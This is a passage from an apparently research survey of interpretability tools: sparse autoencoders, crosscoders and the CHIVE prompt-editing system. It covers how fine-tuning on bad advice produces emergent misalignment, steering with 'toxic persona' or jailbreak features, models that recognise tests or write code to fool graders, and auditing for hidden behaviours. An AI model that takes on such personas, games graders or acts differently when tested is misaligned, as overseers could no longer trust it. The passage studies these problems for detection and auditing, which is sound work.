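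Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the activation at one token of the prompt, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g$ is the rate at which the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation, and a lower loss means the answer is more probable.

Suppose a feature for medical terms is 5 units above its average, but changing it would not affect the answer. Its gradient term is then 0, so its score is 0. A feature for outrage is only 1 unit above its average, but each unit lowers the loss by 0.3, so its score is $-(-0.3) \times 1 = 0.3$. Outrage therefore ranks first by attribution, even though medical terms would rank first by size.

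Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice. Each pair had one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. They ranked features by the difference in attribution between the two kinds of answer. The top 100 included more features that could steer misalignment up or down than the top 100 ranked by change in activation. This method requires more knowledge of the behaviour, because someone has to sort the answers into aligned and misaligned first.

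The highest-ranked feature also ranked first for another model, which endorsed users' beliefs too readily. Steering with this feature had the strongest effect on both problems. GPT-5 described the texts that most activate the feature as long political argument and emotionally charged commentary, but described the steered answers as provocative and aggressive. The researchers named the feature "provocative". An auditor who had read only the description of the activating texts might well have overlooked it.

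Sorting features by how much they increased had also hidden those that decreased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the other end of the list and found that several of the features that decreased most after the bad-advice training represent a helpful assistant. Steering experiments linked these features to good behaviour, so the training appears to have weakened one character as well as strengthening others.

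### Replications and rival explanations

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four models that anyone can download. The researchers compared versions trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with versions trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose, and features for refusal and for the assistant's identity fell. Steering Google's Gemma 3 27B with a single jailbreak feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad-advice training in any of the four models.

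This is good evidence that the finding does not depend on GPT-4o or on OpenAI's SAE. But most of the 200 features that rose most in each comparison had nothing to do with misbehaviour, so Vetter and colleagues read the labels and chose about 30 candidates per model by hand. About one in five of these induced misalignment. For comparison, they steered three of the models with features drawn at random from the same lists:

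| Model | Chosen by label | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The figures are average rates of misaligned answers, with each feature steered at the most effective strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Choosing features by label clearly helped a lot, and the people choosing knew what kind of behaviour they had to explain. A feature's rank by size of change did not correlate with its effect under steering. The ranking reduced each dictionary of at least 131,000 features to a readable list, but researchers could instead have searched all the labels for words like "jailbreak". Steering with features found by such a search would show how much the ranking contributed.

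Steering with a feature also doesn't fully reproduce or reverse the effects of the bad advice. Vetter and colleagues steered against the features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2, but this failed to remove the misalignment across all subjects. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that steering with the toxic persona feature caused more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, and that no single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the misaligned models. The toxic persona feature is therefore probably one of several causes.

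Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. After such training, models asked to play various personas gave more extreme and less consistent answers to questionnaires. In one large Qwen model, the activations for different personas spanned fewer dimensions than before the training. Both this and the villain explanation could be true. A loss of distinctness is a property of the whole set of activations, so a ranked list of single features would probably not reveal it.

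The choice of grader could also have affected which features looked important. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold, and can include answers that reflect lost ability rather than malice. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Wang and colleagues selected their ten features with a single overall score, so a different score might have led to a different ten.

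### One dictionary for two developers' models

Wang and colleagues could use one SAE for both versions of GPT-4o because a short period of training leaves most of a model's activations with the same meaning. A shared SAE does not work for models from different developers, because the 500th number in a layer of one model has no particular relation to the 500th number in a layer of another, and the layers may differ in length.

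A crosscoder gets around this with one dictionary for both models. Like Wu and Che's dictionary for four models, it has a single set of features $f_i$, and each feature has its own direction in each model:

$$\hat x^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat x^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

If model A uses a feature and model B does not, then $d_i^B$ should be short. Researchers measure this with the relative norm

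$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one that only model A uses scores 1. If the two directions have lengths 3 and 1, the score is 0.75.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use the method on models with different designs. Training rewards a feature more if it helps rebuild both models' activations, so features that belong to only one model tend to be learned late or not at all. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports a similar bias towards shared features when the two models' activations differ substantially. To counter this bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model, usually 5%, and prevented the other model from using it. On artificial data with known concepts,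 their version recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives.

Researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. In Qwen's part of the feature dictionary, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They found another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, and features for claiming to be ChatGPT and for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material in OpenAI's. Because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, finding a Communist Party feature in it is a less independent replication than finding one in an unrelated model would be.

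### Testing whether the differences are real

Steering gave the clearest evidence for the Communist Party feature in Qwen. The model normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers raised the feature and a more truthful answer when they lowered it. The second result matters more because it suggests that the feature contributes to the normal refusal. Raising the American exceptionalism feature made Llama assert American superiority, but lowering it had no interpretable effect, so there is less reason to think that it shapes Llama's usual answers.

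Lowering the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work. Raising the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They translated the feature's direction through this map, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similar the results were. All the main features got the maximum score for exclusivity. A low similarity could also mean that the map translated the direction badly, and the researchers call their score a proxy. They also point out that both models may have a concept even when only one has the feature. For example, Llama may contain information about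 the Communist Party's positions without having any one direction for agreeing with them.

A crosscoder can show differences that do not exist. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, therefore trains a second crosscoder as a control on data without systematic differences, and accepts the main crosscoder's results only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the control. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method needs such a control even more, because it reserves parts of the dictionary for exclusive features, and these would fill up even if the two models were identical. This may help explain why most of the exclusive features they found did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

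Chance in training also affected which features the crosscoders found. Five crosscoders were trained on the Llama and Qwen models with different random starts or reserved shares. All five contained the Communist Party feature and four contained the American exceptionalism feature, but each of the narrower Chinese political features appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trained a single crosscoder could easily miss one of these narrower features.

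### Were the differences surprising?

Jiralerspong and Bricken say earlier research had led them to expect the ideological features. They had also filtered the features for potentially concerning labels before testing any of them, which favours worries that the field already has. The copyright feature is the exception, because they had not known that GPT-OSS-20B differed from the other model in this way. They offer it as an example of an "unknown unknown".

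Copyright refusal is a fair example of an unexpected answer, though the idea is familiar and the behaviour is plausible for a model from a company that faces copyright lawsuits. Anyone who thought of testing for it could have found it with a few prompts, but the crosscoder gave researchers the idea to test.

A language model can also suggest differences between two models by reading their outputs, without a dictionary. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved method of this kind performed about as well as an SAE-based one and usually described differences more abstractly. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when the outputs of several models were compared at once, more of the differences proposed from SAE features held up on checking. With only two models, the methods did about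 equally well. These results don't test crosscoders directly, but they leave open whether Jiralerspong and Bricken could have found the copyright refusals by having a language model read enough transcripts.

### CHIVE's four steps

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that starts from behaviour instead of features. It finds odd answers in ordinary conversations and explains them by changing the prompt.

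1. Sample. The target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real users' conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.

2. Screen. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. It keeps a behaviour that scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour and stays fixed from then on.

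3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, typically 10 to 15 times for the evaluation data. After each edit the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate language model uses the fixed question to count how often the behaviour occurs.

4. Verify. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations that scored at least 8 for their evaluation.

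In one investigation, the target model, Gemma 3 27B, had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. The function takes two inputs, max and min, picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually answered 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one. Other names that suggest the ends of a range, such as upper and lower, brought the error back, while neutral names suppressed it. The model had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

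In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Few people would have predicted that "hooked" would change a story's genre, but the explanation is easy to understand afterwards, so this too is an unexpected answer.

CHIVE needs no labels for the causes it looks for, but people influenced which behaviours it selects as unexpected. When the screening model had only written criteria, it picked dull and repetitive behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues revised the instructions many times and gave the model examples from a pool of 185. They say this stage took the most manual effort.

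### Testing the tools on ordinary behaviour

The investigations provided a test for tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. A predictor agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times per claim:

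- The activation oracle, a kind of tool that AuditBench also included, answers questions about the target model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder is trained to write a free description of an activation.
- The SAE tool lists the 15 most active features at chosen tokens, with their automatic labels.

The score below is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The claims concern 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma 3 27B.

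| What the predictor used | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools did not help with a second target model either, or when the predictors could make more calls and see more tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also ran another model overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

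The predictors used the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The code came from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, and the transcript alone suggested that the decompiler context had caused the error. The natural-language autoencoder described the compiler trick at every token and never mentioned decompilers. From this, the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the explanation and would repeat it without the decompiler context.

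The same tool misled the predictor about an invented detail. A user asked about goals set by streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly expected Gemma to choose the same channel even after the default was edited.

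### Why the outputs rarely contained the cause

A claim connects something in the prompt to something in the answer. The tools' descriptions almost always included both, but a reader could already see them in the transcript. In a sample of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only three (0.6%).

Vaguer clues were more common. A judge found at least one for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Whether a claim had such clues was therefore somewhat informative, but adding this to the transcript-only prediction raised the score by only 0.001. With this tool, the predictor was also more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

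This helps explain why the same kinds of tools had worked in earlier auditing games. A model with a planted secret often represents a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. But the name of an input to randomNum belongs in the conversation, so a list of active features will include it whether or not it caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. They allowed the predictors only to read the activations. Predictors that could also steer the target model might have done better, but steering is close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict.

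Karvonen and colleagues add two cautions about applying the result elsewhere. First, most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Developers often use interpretability to study more sophisticated behaviours, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, and these may have clearer representations. Second, the test needed cases with a known answer, which anyone could find by editing the prompt, but the tools would be most valuable where no such check exists. The researchers still consider failure on simple, checkable causes a bad sign for harder ones.

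The choice of claims also limits what the test can show about discovering new concepts. Every true claim came from an edit that the investigator had thought of, so the test contains no causes that only an activation tool could have revealed. The researchers also filtered out behaviours without a concrete mechanism, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after small changes to the prompt. Some of these may be noise, but behaviour with a cause that people have no concept for would look much the same. The tools didn't help on the unfiltered claims either, though a predictor could hardly recognise such a cause from labels in ordinary words.

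### Suggesting a cause and confirming it

Defenders of activation tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In all four cases, each model gave the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

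There were only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. But the result suggests a useful test of whether the SAE contributed the idea of a toxic persona. Someone could describe emergent misalignment to a language model from before 2025 and see whether it proposes that the misaligned model has learned to play a villain. If it usually did, the SAE's contribution would have been to identify the feature and make the steering tests possible, which is still useful.

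Researchers need a behaviour to explain before they can guess its cause. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with two models and no particular difference in mind, and found one through the copyright feature. That feature is therefore better evidence for unsupervised discovery than the toxic persona, although the persona work has been replicated more and its causal claims have been tested more rigorously.

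In each of these studies, the evidence for a cause came from an intervention. A CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars and tests the cause directly, because it edits the actual prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Steering is harder to interpret, since a strong push along a direction can produce behaviour that the direction never causes at its normal values. Removing an unwanted behaviour by lowering a feature is better evidence than producing it by raising the feature, provided the model's other answers stay normal.

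Editing a prompt cannot always isolate the cause of a behaviour. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so, but a prompt that looks less like a test will also differ in other ways. Anthropic uses activation tools for such questions when it assesses new models. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

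## Hypotheses drawn from headlines, speeches and human preferences

Researchers can also use features to study questions about the world outside the network, such as which headlines people click or which of two chatbot answers they prefer. A social scientist usually begins such a study with a hypothesis, for instance that negative headlines attract clicks. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used an SAE to suggest the hypotheses.

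### From embeddings to hypotheses

HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva, Peng and colleagues, starts from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to summarise whole texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already applied SAEs to embeddings of scientific abstracts. HypotheSAEs added an outcome for each text, such as how many clicks it received, and used it to choose among the SAE's features.

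1. Train. An SAE learns features from the embeddings.

2. Select. A regression picks the features that best predict the outcome.

3. Label. A language model describes each selected feature, and the description becomes a hypothesis.

The regression in step 2 solves

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ holds the outcomes of $N$ texts, $Z$ holds their feature values, and $\beta$ has one weight per feature. The second term pushes weights to zero, as the sparsity penalty does with an SAE's features. The researchers adjust $\lambda$ until exactly 20 weights remain. (For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace the first term with the error of a logistic regression.)

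### One headline hypothesis from start to finish

The headlines come from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing articles. It ran thousands of experiments in which each visitor was randomly shown one of several headlines for the same article. Movva, Peng and colleagues took the most and least clicked headlines from each experiment and tried to predict which got more clicks. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for tuning and 4,400 for the final test.

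They trained two SAEs, with 256 and 32 features, and pooled the features. For each pair of headlines, they subtracted one headline's feature values from the other's. For example, if "Nobody was ready for her answer" scores 2 on some feature and "She answered a question about her job" scores 0, the difference is 2. If the higher-scoring headline tends to win across thousands of pairs, and no other feature carries the same information, the regression gives this feature a positive weight.

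The researchers then gave GPT-4o ten headlines that activated the feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked it three times to propose a concept that separated them. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checked 200 headlines for each proposed concept, and the researchers kept the proposal that best matched the feature. One feature received the label "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared".

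For the final test, GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out headlines fit the label. The SAE was no longer involved. The researchers computed the separation score,

$$S(\hat Z) = \big|\, E[Y \mid \hat Z = 1] - E[Y \mid \hat Z = 0] \,\big|$$

where $\hat Z$ is 1 if a headline fits the label and $Y$ is 1 if it won. The score for surprise was 0.16, which would be the result if, say, 62% of headlines with surprise won and 46% of those without it. The effect remained significant in a regression with all 20 hypotheses, at a threshold of 0.0025 to allow for the 20 tests. It is still a weak predictor. Someone who knew only which headlines mention surprise would rank a random winner above a random loser about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

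Random assignment means that the choice of headline caused the difference in clicks, but surprise may not be the reason, because headlines that mention it may also be vaguer or promise more. Editing a headline to add or remove only the mention of surprise, much as CHIVE edits prompts, would isolate its effect.

Movva, Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a feature can lose when words replace it. If $Z$ is 1 when the feature is active, and $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, then

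$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\, \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Recall is how often the label applies when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the label applies. Most concepts are rare, so the denominator is close to 1. If both measures were 84%, about the average level of agreement in the study, the loss could be as large as 0.16. A feature could therefore have an effect as large as that of surprise while its label has no effect. The theorem explains why accurate labels matter, but the evidence that a headline hypothesis is true has to come from the held-out test.

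### Datasets, baselines and ratings

The researchers also looked for hypotheses about the star ratings in 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews and about the party of speakers in the US Congress of 2005 to 2007. They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table gives the number that were significant on held-out texts and, in brackets, how well all 20 together predicted the outcome.

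| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Significant, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

The scores in brackets are the share of variance explained for Yelp and, for the other two datasets, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. HypotheSAEs finds far more significant hypotheses but predicts only slightly better overall, and HypoGeniC predicts Yelp ratings slightly better than it does. The count favours hypotheses that don't overlap, which makes sense if researchers want a varied list. But with 10,000 held-out reviews, even near-duplicates can be significant. For example, the 15 significant Yelp hypotheses include rude or aggressive behaviour from staff,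 rude or unprofessional behaviour from staff, and criticism of the staff's attitude.

Three researchers in computational science rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and Congress. According to Movva, Peng and colleagues, the raters found 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 hypotheses helpful, 29 interpretable and 23 both. BERTopic came second with seven that were both, but it had only 11 significant hypotheses. That is 64%, compared with 77% for HypotheSAEs, so most of HypotheSAEs' lead comes from having more hypotheses.

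The SAE mainly made the patterns easier to put into words. The researchers also removed it and labelled other numbers instead. The best of these versions, which selected directly from the 1,536 numbers in each embedding, produced 30 significant hypotheses. Its average predictive score was 0.706, compared with 0.717 with the SAE. But its labels matched what they described much less well, with an average agreement of 0.55, against 0.84 for SAE features.

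### What annotators prefer in chatbot answers

The audits described earlier involved invented biases of reward models. Real reward models learn from preference data, in which people choose between two answers to the same prompt. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to seven such datasets to find out what people preferred.

They trained an SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. Its 32 features represent ways in which paired answers differ, and about four are active for any pair. GPT-5 described each feature, and the researchers dropped any feature whose description did not significantly match its values on 300 other pairs. They then estimated the effect of each remaining feature $z_j$ with

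$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

where $y$ is 1 if people chose the first answer, $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell_\Delta$ prevents a general liking for long answers from showing up as a liking for something else.

| Dataset | Quality of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen |
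|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

On LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, people often chose an answer with toxic content over one that correctly refused. Annotators for the HH-RLHF dataset preferred the refusal. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may be training their models on contradictory preferences.

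The sustainability result shows that a correct label can mislead. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant digressions about sustainability rather than expressing hostility to environmentalism. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant.

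Movva, Milli and colleagues found that their features together achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features helpful and all 47 interpretable. Some annotators had written down their reasons, which were not part of the SAE's input. A language model judged that 60% of these reasons matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features clearly capture part of people's reasons, though the 33% match rate for inactive features suggests that many labels are broad enough to fit almost anything.

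In the strongest check, the researchers took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the most extreme values on the refusal feature, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably decline. The original preferences in those pairs had therefore made the model less safe. Now that the problem is known, a language model could pick the pairs by identifying which answers refuse, and that comparison would show whether the SAE was needed to select them.

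People had already noticed that training on LMArena data makes models less safe, so the feature explained a known problem. Movva, Milli and colleagues also mention that Zeng and others found unsafe LMArena choices without an SAE, by prompting language models and grouping their outputs.

### Known inputs and unknown outputs

These applications appeared as many researchers were losing confidence in SAEs. Peng and colleagues respond to two large evaluations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on a language model's activations and another on SAE features computed from those activations. The SAE classifier did not do better, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong.

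Zhengxuan Wu and other researchers compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with other methods on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE. Prompting and further training were also better than the SAE at making a model include a given concept in its answers. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

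Peng and colleagues accept the results and explain why they are unsurprising. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it cannot add information, and an imperfect reconstruction loses some. For steering, asking for a concept works well because developers train language models to follow instructions. In all these tasks, somebody supplies the concept at the start. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the task is to find the concept, because people using classifiers and prompts must specify what to look for, while an SAE provides a list to choose from.

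HypotheSAEs is their first example of success. The second is a 2025 study by Lindsey and other researchers of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model wrote a first line ending in "grab it" and a second ending in "rabbit". Using a close relative of the SAE, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active right after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Further experiments, in which they intervened on the model, confirmed that it had planned the rhyme rather than finding one only at the end of the line.

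Peng and colleagues say such mechanisms are "difficult to forecast". The precision of the features also mattered, because a feature for animals in general would not have shown that the model had selected a particular rhyme. But planning is a familiar idea, and many poets choose a rhyme before writing the line. Even if everyone had expected the model to improvise, the finding would be an unexpected answer rather than an unanticipated concept. The unsupervised search helped most by suggesting that the model might plan. Researchers who already suspected this could have trained a probe at the end of the first line to predict the last word of the second, without knowing that the word would be "rabbit".

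A better example from the same work is how Claude added 36 and 59. One feature represented a last digit of 5, another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and the model combined them to get 95. A researcher would have to think of splitting the sum this way before probing for it.

### Is an unknown concept enough?

The five people who wrote the position paper also wrote "Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation", so their main example of success is their own work. Their argument could still be right, but the cases in earlier sections fit it poorly. The agents in AuditBench were looking for unknown concepts, and the SAE tool hardly helped them. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE labels did not help predict the causes of a model's behaviour.

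Unlike most auditors, the headline researchers had a measured outcome. They used clicks on thousands of headline pairs to narrow 288 features to 20 before anyone read a label. An auditor who lacks such an outcome must read a long list of features without knowing which ones matter. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that SAEs help when the concept is unknown but researchers can already measure what it should explain.

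Later testing on labelled data can expose a false hypothesis, but it cannot recover a concept for which the SAE has no feature. On headlines, the full set of SAE features predicted the winner noticeably less well than the original embeddings, with a ranking score 0.08 lower. The features therefore lacked some information about what attracts clicks, even before any were selected. Making the SAE larger did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to learn from.

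### Asking a newer language model

The comparison between HypotheSAEs and prompting is out of date, and it was uneven to begin with. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write labels, and both models date from 2024. Some models can now read all 8,800 pairs of headlines (roughly 350,000 tokens) at once, whereas Movva, Peng and colleagues say that a language model can consider only a few examples at a time. Reading the headlines wouldn't measure which qualities predict clicks, but an agent that can run code could propose a hypothesis, have a cheap model mark which headlines fit it, calculate the effect and try again.

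More recent comparisons have had mixed results. The method used by Movva, Milli and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, a prompting method that also missed the unsafe LMArena choices. Kempf and colleagues found that a better prompting method did about as well as an SAE at describing how two models differ. A fair test would give a 2026 model the training pairs, a way to run code and the same budget as HypotheSAEs. Until someone runs this test, the result of 45 significant hypotheses against 20 applies only to 2024 models.

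The SAE is likely to keep its cost advantage. Once it is trained, researchers can compute every feature for every text almost for free, whereas a language model has to process each text again to check a new idea. On the Congress data, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and HypoGeniC cost $11.02, although HypoGeniC used less than a fifth as much training data.

### Familiar words and new claims

A hypothesis in common words can still be unexpected if the relationship it describes was unknown. Slides from NBER, a US economic research organisation, similarly recommend that economists use machine learning to discover what to measure and then analyse it with conventional methods.

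Showing that nobody already knew the relationship is harder. Movva, Peng and colleagues tested whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier findings. An earlier study had used a language model to produce five hypotheses about the same headlines. Together, those five scored 0.59 at ranking winning headlines above losing ones. Adding the 15 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the score to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. For the congressional speeches, 28 of 33 hypotheses remained significant after the researchers accounted for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other.

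These tests show that the new hypotheses contain extra information, but a more precise version of an old idea can pass them. Other researchers had already found that emotionally intense words attract clicks, and surprise is an intense emotion. NLParam, a competing method, also produced the hypothesis that an element of surprise helps, with nearly the same separation score. A more direct test of novelty would be to show editors and marketing researchers the list without the results and ask them to guess which qualities raise clicks. They would probably get surprise right but might do worse on the finding that headlines about actions that benefit a community get fewer clicks.

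None of these studies could easily have produced a new category, because every hypothesis is a short description written by a language model, and Movva, Milli and colleagues discarded features whose descriptions did not fit. A feature that predicts people's choices well but fits no description would be the best candidate for an unnamed category, so the discarded features are worth re-examining.

### The outcome decides what counts

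Changing the outcome would change the hypotheses, even with the same texts and the same SAE. Restaurant ratings mostly produce hypotheses about praise and complaints. When the outcome is whether a person or an AI wrote a text, the search finds signs of AI writing, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses to build detectors.

Both headlines in an Upworthy pair advertise the same article, so the finding that environmental issues reduce clicks means that a headline tends to do worse if it mentions the environment when the alternative does not. It does not show that people avoid environmental articles.

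In the Congress data, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker is the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural request. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority runs the schedule, so the phrase probably reflects who was in charge more than what Republicans believe. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for such factors when they select features, but they have to think of the factors first.

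The outcome affects even the supposedly unsupervised step, because Movva, Peng and colleagues chose the size of each SAE by how well its features predicted the outcome on the tuning data. Size determines how finely the features divide the texts. In their example, a small SAE trained on restaurant reviews might have one feature for price, while a larger one might have separate features for high and low prices. They also chose how specific the labels should be, which they call a "judgment call" that depends on what the researcher needs.

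*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids part of this problem. It uses an SAE trained on other texts, keeps features whether or not they predict an outcome, and tests many hypotheses at once. Testing more hypotheses means that each one needs stronger evidence. With the correction that Movva, Peng and colleagues used, the significance threshold is 0.0025 for 20 hypotheses, but it would be about 0.00001 for all 4,096 features of their Congress SAE. A weak effect like that of surprise would need much more data to meet the stricter threshold.

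## Features of protein and genome models checked against biology

Networks trained on proteins or DNA learn from sequences that evolution produced rather than from human writing, so their features need not follow categories that people already use. This also makes the features harder to interpret. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, points out that people can't understand a DNA sequence just by looking at it, as they can a sentence. But biologists can look up a proposed category in databases of known genes and protein parts, or change a molecule in the laboratory and measure what happens.

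### Matching protein features to known annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting letters hidden from it. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons. Each layer got its own dictionary of 10,240 features.

They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts annotate by hand. They took 50,000 proteins and 433 concepts, including binding sites, structural patterns and domains (sections of a protein with their own structure or function). For each pair of feature and concept they computed

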